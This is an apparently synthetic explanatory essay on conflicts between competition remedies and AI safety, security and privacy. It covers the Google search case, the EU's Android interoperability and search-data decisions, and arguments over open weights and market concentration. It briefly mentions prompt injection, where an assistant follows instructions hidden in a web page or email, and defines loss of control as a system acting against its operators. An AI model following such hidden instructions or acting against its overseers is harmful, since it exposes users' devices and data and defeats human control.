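# Conflicts between competition remedies and AI safety, security and privacy

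## Competition remedies and the aims they can conflict with

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, restricts what powerful firms may do to keep rivals out of their markets. A remedy is what a court or authority orders, or a law requires, to restore competition. Remedies range from banning one clause in a contract to forcing a firm to sell a division. In technology markets, they often require a firm to give rivals access, for example by sharing data with them or letting their products work on its phones.

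Competition lawyers have traditionally judged such orders by their effect on prices, choice and innovation. In artificial intelligence, the same orders can also affect safety, security and privacy. A capable model may help an intruder break into a hospital's network. A phone holds its owner's messages, and a search log holds questions that people never meant anyone else to read. Rivals have good commercial reasons to want access to models, phones and search logs, but other people may be harmed if that access is misused or poorly secured.

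The issue is current, as France hosted a G7 competition summit on the key inputs into AI in Paris on 4 December 2026. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, announced the summit in *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Orders after a violation, and standing duties

Under the older approach, a US court, or the European Commission in the EU, can impose a final remedy only after an authority has established improper conduct. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, forbids firms to monopolise a market. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) forbids a dominant firm to abuse its position. Neither provision prohibits a firm from being large.

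In the US government's search case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly by paying phone makers, carriers and browser developers to make it the exclusive default search engine. Mehta (2025) decided the remedy a year later in *United States v. Google LLC*. Under the precedents he applied, a section 2 remedy must free the market from the unlawful conduct, take the fruits of the violation from the defendant, and leave no practices in place that would probably lead to monopoly again. The remedy must also reflect how strongly the evidence ties the conduct to the survival of the monopoly. Mehta acknowledged that Google also had a very good search engine.

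This route is slow. The government sued Google in 2020, but the remedy decision came in September 2025 and the final judgment that December, according to Sharma (2026), *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*. The appeals court had still not scheduled oral argument when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October. The market changed in the meantime. No witness at the liability trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing described it as central. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a scoring framework for AI policy, treats the capacity of competition agencies as a separate variable because antitrust law works largely after the fact and depends heavily on who has the staff and money to bring cases.

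The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes standing duties in advance on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, without requiring proof that they did anything wrong. The European Commission designated Google Search, Android, Chrome and several other Google services in September 2023, and Google has had to comply fully since March 2024. Where the meaning of a duty is open to dispute, the Commission can issue a specification decision, which spells out how the gatekeeper must carry it out. It issued two to Google on 16 July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). These decisions are binding but carry no fines, because compliance is judged in a separate procedure.

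The United Kingdom has a similar regime. Its Competition and Markets Authority designates a firm as having strategic market status in a particular digital activity, then writes conduct requirements for that firm, whereas the DMA applies much the same list of obligations to every gatekeeper.

Whether a remedy comes from a court or from legislation affects what happens when a firm objects that it is dangerous. A judge hears the objection before ordering anything, and may drop the remedy altogether. Under the DMA, the legislature has already decided that the gatekeeper must open its platform, so the argument is mostly about how. That decision may predate the product in question. The EU adopted the DMA in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and one of the DMA's interoperability rules now governs how AI assistants access Android phones.

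### The main kinds of remedy

An access mandate is a duty to let rivals or customers use a firm's model, data, computing power or platform on set terms. In a recent example, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to its messaging service, WhatsApp, for competing AI assistants. The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents* cites the order as evidence of how closely authorities now watch this area. The order was an interim measure, which the Commission can impose before it finishes a case if waiting would risk serious and irreparable damage to competition.

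Data-sharing remedies require a company to give rivals access to its records. Mehta ordered Google to give "Qualified Competitors" part of its search index and part of its data on user behavior. He reasoned that Google's exclusive deals had deprived rivals of the queries they needed to improve. According to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*, a company must meet data-security standards, agree to routine security and privacy audits, present a credible plan to compete, and pose no security risk to the United States to qualify. One of the Commission's July decisions imposes a comparable duty in Europe, and providers of AI chatbots that offer search can claim the data.

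The other July decision is an interoperability mandate, which requires a platform's owner to let outside products work with the platform's functions as its own products do. Google's AI services have full access to Android's features, while competing assistants have only restricted access. By July 2027, users should be able to activate a rival assistant by voice and have it book a taxi in one app or suggest a reply in another. An assistant that does this needs to see and operate other developers' software, and the Commission attached safeguards for privacy, device integrity and security.

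Structural separation means breaking a firm up or making it sell a part. The US plaintiffs asked for the sale of Google's Chrome browser and a contingent sale of Android. They designed their package of remedies partly to stop Google's dominance in search from carrying over into generative AI. Mehta refused both sales because Google had not used either asset to impose the illegal restraints. The government's cross-appeal challenges his refusal to ban Google's payments for default placement, but not his refusal to order the sales. Breakups are less destructive than they sound. Corrigan (2025) points out in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that a firm's spun-off parts carry on, so much of its capacity to develop AI would stay in the economy.

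Open release is the most far-reaching remedy because it gives the asset to everyone. Corrigan describes a historical case that comes close. In 1956 an antitrust settlement required AT&T, then the US telephone monopoly, to license more than 7,800 patents without royalties. Economists later found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, and small and medium-sized companies accounted for a significant share of the new patents. The AI equivalent would be an order to publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone with suitable hardware could then download and run. So far, developers have released open weights by choice, not under a competition order.

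Competition remedies differ in how easily an authority can reverse them. An authority can suspend a rival's access to a platform. It can also tell a recipient to delete shared data, but it has to trust that no copies survive. It cannot recall model weights once they are published.

### The AI supply chain

Corrigan divides the AI supply chain into infrastructure, models and applications. It helps to split infrastructure into chips and cloud computing, and to add the devices people use to access AI, because authorities allege different problems in each part of the chain.

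Chips are the most concentrated layer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as having a near-monopoly on advanced semiconductors, and the Dutch firm ASML as having a nearly total monopoly on the extreme-ultraviolet equipment used to make them. Nvidia, which designs the processors that most AI developers use, held 90% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs) in 2023, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. US authorities have begun to examine how chip firms might extend this power. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports a Federal Trade Commission investigation of the chip designer Arm and a Justice Department inquiry into Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, the platform through which developers share open models. The worry is that Nvidia could steer those developers towards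 its own chips and software, though it has pledged to keep the platform neutral. Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million would normally be too low for the EU to review the merger.

Most AI developers rent their computing power from cloud providers. The three largest providers had 74% of the world market in 2023, according to the OECD. Corrigan puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about two thirds in early 2024. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) notes that the largest providers also distribute AI developers' models to customers and invest in many of those developers.

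Competition among model developers looks stronger. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, and its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers offering the best available performance at a given price rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and each usually holds that position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic.

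Among applications, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy) in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. The Autorité thinks entering this market is easier than growing in it. A newcomer can pay to use another company's model, but it still has to reach users. Companies that control devices and operating systems have an advantage here because they can preinstall their own agents on phones. About 60% of EU users have an Android device.

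AI customers can have plenty of choice at one layer and very little at the layer beneath it. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that competing models can run on the same cloud or the same chips. Market shares therefore need careful interpretation. The OECD also notes that concentration alone does not establish a competition problem, which depends on how the firms behave.

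### Safety, security and privacy

Firms and officials often mention these aims in one breath, but they fail in different ways.

Safety concerns what an AI system can do, including hazardous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, and loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi mention the risk that non-experts might use general-purpose models to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or to mount powerful cyberattacks. They consider this risk far beyond the scope of antitrust. A safety failure can occur without a fault in the product, because the model may do exactly what its user asks. The victims usually have no dealings with the developer or the user, and a single failure could cause very great harm.

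Security means protecting systems from attackers who get into a phone, server or account without permission and steal or damage what is there. Such attacks depend on a weakness, which engineers can often repair once they know about it. Security and safety overlap when someone steals the weights of a dangerous model, because the theft is a security failure and the thief's use of the model may be a safety failure.

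Privacy concerns the exposure of people's records, which can happen without a break-in. For example, a search company might lawfully give its logs to a rival with the names removed. A few queries about a street, an illness and a surname may still reveal who typed them. Once that happens, engineers cannot make the person's illness secret again.

A safeguard for one aim may therefore be useless for another. Even if an auditor confirms that hackers will not reach the rival's copy of the search log, the rival's own analysts may still recognise a neighbour in it.

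### Side effects and excuses

A firm that faces a competition remedy has an interest in calling it dangerous. Sometimes the remedy would cause real harm, and sometimes the objection mainly serves to keep rivals away, but quite often both are true. For example, Corrigan says that the argument that antitrust action would weaken US technological leadership may look self-serving when incumbents promote it, but still has some merit.

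Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos models to selected companies for cybersecurity reasons. The OECD, in a note to its brief, uses the same release as an example of how early partnerships can confer an undue competitive advantage. These descriptions can both be true, because keeping a powerful hacking tool from criminals can also give the chosen companies a head start on everyone else.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* warns that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models, from working together on safety. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown of development. Law360 reported the Trump administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

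A firm's motive is poor evidence for or against its objection to a remedy. It is more useful to ask whether the harm would occur if the firm carried out the remedy as written, whether a milder safeguard would prevent that harm, and how the firm handles the same risk when it comes from its own products or paying partners. EU law calls a reason that excuses exclusionary conduct an objective justification, and accepts it only where the conduct is necessary and proportionate.

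Breakups are a harder case because any harm would come from changed incentives, not from something the firm had to hand over. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) describes frontier companies' incentive to under-evaluate and under-report risks so that they can release models sooner. More rivals might strengthen that incentive. But the paper presents the incentive as a problem of concentrated AI and calls for alternatives to that concentration. The EU's antitrust chief also sees competition as a protection against risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

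| Remedy | Aim most at risk | How the harm would come about |
|---|---|---|
| Access mandate for models or computing power | Safety | The provider must serve a customer it would have turned away, and the customer misuses the capability |
| Data sharing | Privacy | A recipient, or someone who steals the data, links records back to people |
| Interoperability mandate | Security, then privacy | An outside product gains deep permissions on a device, and so does anyone who takes control of that product |
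| Structural separation | Safety | More firms race to release models and spend less time testing them |
| Open release of weights | Safety | Anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it |

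## The view that concentration is the greater danger

Antimonopoly writers think outages, unsafe products and lost privacy are more likely if governments leave AI in the hands of a few firms than if they open the market. They therefore see strong competition remedies as safety measures too.

The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) give the fullest version of this view in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Writing for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, von Thun and Hanley (2024) use a similar analysis to propose a programme for competition authorities in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*. The legal scholar Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, also wants more rivals but distrusts the heavy regulation that Narechania and Sitaraman favour. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation,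 makes many of the same arguments in *Competition in Generative AI* (2024), which asked the European Commission for stronger competition policy.

### Single points of failure

Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a storm, a cyberattack or one employee's mistake at a large cloud provider could stop dozens of AI applications for hours or days. Customers could not easily restart elsewhere, because the large clouds do not interoperate. The Future of Life Institute adds that attackers have good reason to target such a provider, since defence, health and finance services may all depend on it.

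The same can happen with a model. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine hospitals relying for certain diagnoses on one model whose training data contain an error. Doctors in many places would then give patients the same wrong treatment. In normal times a regulator or a competing product might expose the problem, but in a pandemic only one firm might be able to supply such a model. Corrigan (2025), in *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now’s the Time to Stop Them*, calls this dependence a digital monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop.

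Extra suppliers reduce the risk of outages only if they can fail separately. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute pointed out that Meta's Llama 2 model ran on Microsoft's cloud, the Emirati model Falcon 180B on Amazon's, and Mixtral, from the French developer Mistral, on Google's. The OECD has since counted many more leading model developers, but they are little help to a customer whose cloud goes down. A small provider may also have weaker defences than a large one. The risk of outages is therefore a better reason to let customers move between clouds than to increase the number of model developers.

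### Captured regulators

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to supervise it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years.

Concentration makes capture easier because a firm with large profits can pay for more lobbying. Narechania and Sitaraman cite political science research showing that companies and rich individuals have an outsized influence on policy. They also think delay helps incumbents. Early on, officials know too little about a technology to regulate it confidently, and by the time they understand it, the industry is strong enough to resist them. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that governments should act early, since the structure of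 the AI industry changes much more slowly than its products.

The Future of Life Institute warned that a startup that needs Big Tech's funding can become a useful voice for its lobbying, and gave Mistral as an example. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). France wanted a threshold ten times higher, partly because it feared that Mistral would reach the lower one within a year. Microsoft then agreed to invest €15 million in Mistral, and the Institute thought the two companies had probably been negotiating while legislators were still settling the Act. The timing is suggestive, but it does not prove that Microsoft influenced what Mistral or France asked for.

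The airline example is awkward for some antimonopoly writers. Narechania and Sitaraman, for instance, draw on the same tradition of utility regulation under which the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and entry. Part of their answer is to prefer rules that leave officials little to negotiate. The US Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. An official can enforce such a rule by finding out what the railway owns, without checking whether it treats every customer fairly. Narechania and Sitaraman would similarly separate cloud computing from the AI businesses built on it.

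Von Thun and Hanley also prefer separation. They say the European Commission closed several investigations of Google with conduct rules that Google had largely designed, and that critics later accused it of failing to comply. They would consider making Big Tech firms sell their cloud businesses. They suggest separating foundation models (large models that developers adapt for many uses) from operating systems, and chips from cloud services.

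### Buyers with a choice

Narechania and Sitaraman describe a company that controls the only good data for cancer diagnosis. It could charge hospitals more while spending less on accuracy, because they would have no other supplier. A police force might similarly be stuck with biased facial recognition software after the seller had driven out its competitors. In both cases, Narechania and Sitaraman think either competition or regulation must push the company to improve.

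Frazier argues that buyers can reward safety only if they know the risks of each product and can choose among models that differ in safety, capability and price. He thinks buyers' knowledge is improving, partly because California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose certain safety information. He suggests that companies may adopt xAI's Grok more slowly than some versions of ChatGPT with comparable capabilities because they consider it riskier. That guess is plausible, but he gives no sales figures to support it.

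Frazier himself says the second condition was far from met in January 2026, when OpenAI had about 60% of the consumer market. He would make it easier for new firms to enter the market with public datasets, publicly funded computing power and shared research on problems such as alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). These measures would not require existing firms to hand anything over.

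### Data extraction as a result of market power

People often give up their data in exchange for online services. A firm without serious rivals can therefore demand more data in return, even if the service stays free. Von Thun and Hanley point out that Facebook began to exploit user data aggressively only after it had overtaken its main competitor, MySpace, in the early 2010s.

Those who see concentration as the greater danger expect data collection to entrench leading AI developers. Developers use records of people's conversations to improve their models, and better models attract more users, who supply more conversations. A new company starts without such records and falls further behind as the leader gathers more, which gives the leader another reason to collect them.

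Facebook's history is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The company also grew much larger and went public in those years, and either change could have led it to seek more advertising revenue. Rivals funded by advertising may also compete by collecting more data. However, Narechania and Sitaraman cite an unpublished paper by Yifei Wang as evidence that competition has a causal effect on privacy. If they are right, a data-sharing order has privacy benefits as well as drawbacks. It exposes some existing records to new recipients, but may later give users a less intrusive service to switch to.

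### Safety claims that keep rivals out

Incumbents defended their position by appealing to the public interest long before AI. Frazier recounts that Western Union, the dominant US telegraph company, justified its growing market share by citing the need for a seamless national network. Yet in the 1880s Americans paid 38 cents to send ten words, while people in England paid 25 cents for twenty.

In AI, the public-interest claim is often about danger. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced systems could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objects that, "in the name of safety", a handful of companies are coming to decide who may work at the frontier. When a company withholds a model for both safety and commercial reasons, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos, outsiders often cannot tell how much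 each reason counted, because the company has the model and most of the test results. Apple's and Google's security objections to opening their phones also raise the suspicion of a commercial motive.

Independent researchers could check such claims if they had access to the best models. According to the Future of Life Institute, industry produced 32 leading models in 2022 and universities only three, which made it harder for academics to evaluate systemic risks. Von Thun and Hanley say one advantage of open-source AI is that it lets outside researchers look for harmful biases.

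Incumbents can also ask for rules that small competitors would struggle to meet. Frazier compares this with the drug industry, where costly trials and long reviews protect established companies from newcomers. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the federal government to apply his proposed rules to all frontier companies, and that the idea has been poorly received outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

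None of this makes the proposed rules wrong. Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that the government should regulate AI but should not let Anthropic and OpenAI write the solution. This narrower conclusion fits the evidence better.

### A safety group asks for strong remedies

In its March 2024 submission to the European Commission, the Future of Life Institute asked the EU to regulate large cloud and model providers like public utilities, with duties to treat customers equally and to ensure safety and security. It also asked the Commission to consider barring companies from owning both general-purpose AI models and other platforms that would let them abuse their position. The Commission could use training computation, as the AI Act does, to identify the largest players.

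The Institute was much more cautious about open weights, because their release can't be undone and malicious users could use them to develop weapons or attack infrastructure. So it supported breaking up corporate power but did not want every capability released.

Narechania and Sitaraman also doubt that open models would solve the problem of concentration, though for commercial reasons. Developers of open models still need chips and cloud services from the dominant firms, which can copy successful open products. Amazon, for example, launched its own database service based on the open-source MongoDB.

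### When the harm falls on strangers

The argument about buyers is weakest where the harm falls mostly on other people. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 per customer and prevents $100 of expected harm. A customer who would bear $30 of that harm gains by paying for the safeguard. But if the customer would bear only $1 of it, they do better with a rival that leaves the safeguard out, although society as a whole loses $90.

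Let H be the expected harm that a safeguard prevents, c its cost, and s the share of the harm that the buyer would bear. The safeguard benefits society when H is greater than c, but a self-interested buyer pays for it only when s × H is greater than c. The share s may be close to 1 for a leak of the buyer's own files, but it is close to 0 for a biological weapon that somebody else builds with the model. A buyer who wants to build such a weapon would prefer a model without the safeguard.

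Competition can therefore improve privacy and reliability while weakening protection against catastrophic misuse. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes this danger as a race to the bottom on safety. Karpf agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but he notes that companies are already racing even though there are only a few of them.

Frazier concedes that having many frontier labs may make loss of control or the theft of model weights more likely. He replies that stagnation under concentration is certain, while the dangers of competition are only possible, and that a decentralised market can correct its mistakes. But the harm in his historical examples falls mainly on buyers, whereas loss of control or stolen weights could also harm people who never bought the model. Western Union's customers paid the high prices themselves, and patients who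 take a new drug bear most of its risk. It is also easier to correct a market's mistakes after a bad product than after an engineered epidemic. His better point is that insurers and company boards will avoid models that could involve them in a costly incident. Buyers would then bear some of the harm, provided that courts can trace it and make them pay.

Narechania and Sitaraman make a more limited case for competition. They call changes to market structure a complement to direct regulation and do not promise that competition will prevent harmful uses. Their suggestions include licensing users and holding cloud or model providers liable for what customers do, which would push providers to screen them. They acknowledge that such duties could make it harder for new firms to enter the market. Their suggestions also show that a bottleneck can help regulators by giving them a convenient place to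 check everyone who goes through it.

Equal-access duties don't have to rule out such checks. Von Thun and Hanley discuss common carriage, the old legal duty of railways and similar businesses to serve all customers on fair terms. Carriers could still turn away drunk passengers and suspected thieves. A cloud provider with the same duty could refuse a customer it had good reason to believe was dangerous, and a duty of "AI neutrality" for models could include a similar exception.

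The Future of Life Institute gives the most convincing reply, which is that legislatures can protect third parties with safety and liability laws, but a company that is "too big to regulate" may treat fines as a business expense. Frazier adds that governments hesitate to push a dominant supplier out of business when the public depends on its product. With several good alternatives, a regulator could suspend an unsafe model without depriving hospitals and businesses of AI. This works only if a safety law already exists and the regulator can enforce it. More developers would also mean more models to inspect, so an agency with a fixed staff could threaten suspension more credibly but lose track of what some companies were doing.

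## The view that some remedies spread danger

People who hold this view object to competition remedies that give more people access to something hazardous or add competitors to a dangerous race. They would refuse some of these remedies and narrow others. They rarely object to every competition remedy. For example, a ban on paying phone makers for default placement gives nobody a new model, dataset or permission, so it creates none of the dangers they fear. AI safety researchers mostly apply the argument to models, while critics of the DMA apply it to phones and search records.

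### Losses that nobody can reverse

The gains from a competition remedy usually arrive slowly. A search engine that receives Google's data this year may improve its results next year and win some users the year after. An authority that decides against ordering the sharing now can still order it later, but it cannot make a dangerous model, a set of private records or the contents of a phone secret again once the wrong person has them. An authority that is unsure should therefore wait, or start with a small step it can reverse.

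Suppose a remedy would bring $10 million a year in benefits but has a 5% chance of causing a permanent net loss of $1 billion, which is an expected loss of $50 million. If a year of testing could show whether the danger was real, waiting would cost at most $10 million and avoid that expected loss. The authority should wait, even though the remedy is 95% likely to be harmless.

Open weights are the clearest example. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that users can strip the safeguards from a published model, and that its developer can't monitor for misuse as it could if customers used the model through the developer's servers. Other people's improvements may also give the model abilities that testing didn't reveal. The paper calls it irresponsible to publish a model that could help create weapons of mass destruction, but it recommends a cost-benefit analysis of each release, not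 a general ban. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of release, with no release for a model that fails the safety criteria. On either approach, a competition authority should not order a company to publish such a model, however concentrated the market is.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

Customers won't pay much to prevent a catastrophe if most of the harm would fall on others, and AI companies have a similar incentive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a "hazard externality", in which each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Bankruptcy reduces that part further, because a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, even if its model causes $1 trillion of damage.

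Rivalry improves what customers notice, such as price, speed and reliability. If a developer spends another three months testing for a rare disaster, customers can't easily see the extra testing, but they can see that a competitor released a better model in the meantime. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, includes the prediction that market pressure will push firms to release models even when they privately expect serious harm. It also includes the more hopeful prediction that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, because the public and regulators would turn against the whole industry.

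That fear has not been enough so far, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which finds that competing AI firms are largely putting off the problem of catastrophic risk. The paper proposes requiring frontier companies to insure against catastrophes, so that insurers would demand minimum safety measures. Companies might also agree on such measures among themselves if antitrust law did not deter them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* reports that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits.

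Neither compulsory insurance nor clearer guidance requires fewer companies. The externality argument therefore mainly supports safety rules. It counts against a competition remedy only where those rules are missing or too weak to handle the added competition.

### Fewer developers to watch

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) made an early case against unrestrained competition. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model is expensive but serving one more customer costs very little, so the largest supplier has the lowest average cost.

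If several companies compete for such a market, each may skimp on safety research and rush to build dangerous capabilities, and society may not have time to set up guardrails. In that scenario, Vipra and Korinek would prefer a monopoly run by a responsible developer. They add that AI safety researchers consider a small number of developers easier to monitor.

They do not develop this last point, but it might be true. A regulator with 30 inspectors can assign ten to each of three companies, but only one to each of 30. Every additional developer is also another place from which someone could steal a model. Suppose each developer has an independent 2% chance of a serious theft in a given year. With *n* developers, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 6% for three developers and 18% for ten.

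Vipra and Korinek saw dangers in concentration too. The profit motive could weaken the commitments to putting safety first that OpenAI and Anthropic had published in early 2023, which might lead anyone who believed them to want those companies to stay ahead. A dominant company could also develop dangerous capabilities faster than a competitive industry would, by spending its monopoly profits on training and using its buying power to corner the supply of chips and engineers. It would also have more influence over its regulators.

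They advised competition authorities to keep the market contestable, so that new companies can realistically challenge the leaders, without aiming for a particular number of developers. Authorities should examine mergers, exclusive deals between cloud providers and model developers, and predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive rivals out). Breakups would be a last resort and would divide companies by function. For instance, investors in frontier developers might have to stay out of the computing power and search businesses. This separation would not add any frontier developers, so the objection about racing largely does not apply.

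Vipra and Korinek also wanted governments to supervise the leading developers much as they do public utilities, with safety audits, possibly licences, and compulsory investment in safety research. They saw a case for requiring developers to serve customers without discrimination. Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, discloses support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but Vipra and Korinek's proposals would constrain all four companies.

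### Who makes the case against the DMA

Two policy organisations have prominently applied similar arguments to phones and search data. EPICENTER, the European Policy Information Center, is a network of twelve think tanks that has promoted a free-market perspective in EU debates since 2014. It says it accepts no taxpayer funding, but this does not identify its funders. LobbyFacts' *European Policy Information Center (EPICENTER)* lists declared EU lobbying costs of €100,000 to €199,999 for 2020, though LobbyFacts warns that this may be an overstatement.

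The other is the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). ICLE's *About Us* describes it as a nonpartisan, privately funded research centre that has "industry partners", takes no government grants and does no contract research. Its scholars disclose on their blog, Truth on the Market, that ICLE's supporters have included Amazon, Facebook and Google.

ICLE and EPICENTER are not fully independent of each other. Colangelo (2025) warned in *Living Dangerously*, a paper for EPICENTER, that the DMA could weaken platform security, and he is also affiliated with ICLE. Google's funding of ICLE is a good reason to check ICLE's claims about Google, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

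### The argument from device security

*The DMA Compliance Trap*, an EPICENTER briefing by Năsulea and Năsulea (2026), starts from the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access it needs to do its job. The briefing argues that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires this restraint, while the DMA requires Google to give outside AI assistants access as effective as its own. An assistant that can listen through the microphone, read the screen and make payments is a valuable target. An attacker may not need to break into it, because in a prompt injection attack the assistant reads and follows instructions hidden in a web page or email.

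The briefing also cites the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when one faulty update from a reputable security company with deep access to its customers' computers caused outages around the world. The example supports both sides of the debate, because deep access made the fault destructive and the dependence of so many organisations on one supplier made it widespread.

Even honest developers of assistants may let attackers in. In *Consultation on the proposed measures for Alphabet to ensure interoperability with Android*, Rogers (2026), who has about 27 years' experience in mobile security, says spyware companies set up front companies, bribe individuals and target small suppliers that can't defend themselves. They already misuse accessibility features for disabled people, because these can read the screen and press buttons. Engineers can fix such a flaw once they find it, but they can't recover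 the messages the spyware has copied. Rogers adds that some spyware attacks have led to deaths.

ICLE objected to the standard of proof in the Commission's draft measures, which would have required Google to have "objective and verifiable evidence" of a risk before restricting access. Such evidence seldom exists before a new kind of attack occurs, and security engineers normally plan for attacks that nobody has yet carried out. ICLE wanted the measures to allow temporary restrictions on the most sensitive functions. It also doubted that the remedy would do much for competition, since ChatGPT accounted for about 70% of chatbot use in the EU in April 2026 and people mostly used AI services on desktop computers. The desktop use is weak evidence, since people may use rival assistants less on phones partly because those assistants can do less there.

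These criticisms all came before the final decision of July 2026, which covers 11 Android features, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) welcome that the decision lets Google make developers qualify for access to some of these features. But they say it also requires Google to let any app get continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen content, and lets users bypass the qualification process for other features. They warn of "irreparable harm". Both run Android security at Google, so they are not neutral, but they now object to particular permissions rather than to opening the system at all.

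### The argument from privacy

Năsulea and Năsulea think the companies that receive search data under the DMA will often protect it less well than Google does. A contract may forbid these companies from using the data for advertising or profiling people, but Google would struggle to check what dozens of them in several countries were doing with their copies.

Manne, Auer and Zúñiga (2026), in *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing under Article 6(11)*, written for ICLE, argue that privacy risk depends on who holds the data as well as on what the data contain. The draft measures opened the data to any company that offered a search engine in the European Economic Area. As with stolen models, the risk grows with the number of holders, because one careless recipient is enough to cause a leak. The paper proposes starting recipients on synthetic or filtered data and giving them more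 only after an audit and a security review.

They also call privacy a "binding constraint", meaning that the Commission should not loosen the protection if the anonymised data prove less useful than rivals had hoped. The remedy could then have little effect, because anonymisation removes the rare queries from which a search engine learns most. Năsulea and Năsulea cite evidence that Google's own proposed method left out about 99% of queries, though Google had little reason to look for a method that would leave its rivals more.

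Manne and colleagues doubt that rivals would lose much. They cite testimony by Google's expert in the US search case, which implied that user data explained only about 3% of the measured quality gap between Google and Microsoft's Bing. Judge Mehta still ordered Google to share some of its user data.

### How much danger a remedy adds

A permanent harm can still be too small or unlikely to justify refusing a remedy. If the chance of the $1 billion loss were 0.5% instead of 5%, the expected loss would be $5 million, and a year's delay could cost about twice as much as it saved. The delay is also useless unless someone uses the time to test.

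The risk of a remedy should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could do anyway. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Restricting access to a closed model may therefore only delay people from getting a capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) values a restriction by how long it delays each kind of user, how useful the missing capability would have been to them, and how many defenders get access in the meantime. Refusing access might delay an amateur criminal by a year but a well-funded government hardly at all.

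Supporters of restriction can reply that a delay of a few months is sometimes enough. When a model can find security flaws, hospitals and software companies with early access can repair their systems before criminals get the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes tying this head start to concrete milestones, such as tested patches, so that it doesn't become a permanent privilege.

An authority also cannot always pursue competition later, because a challenger that runs out of money while officials wait may never return. Vipra and Korinek warn that remedies in digital markets often come too late. The usual answer is that another startup can replace a failed one, but deaths from an engineered epidemic are permanent. This is persuasive for models that could help make biological weapons, but much less so for search data and phone permissions. Failures there can be terrible for the people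 affected, but an authority can stop further sharing or withdraw access.

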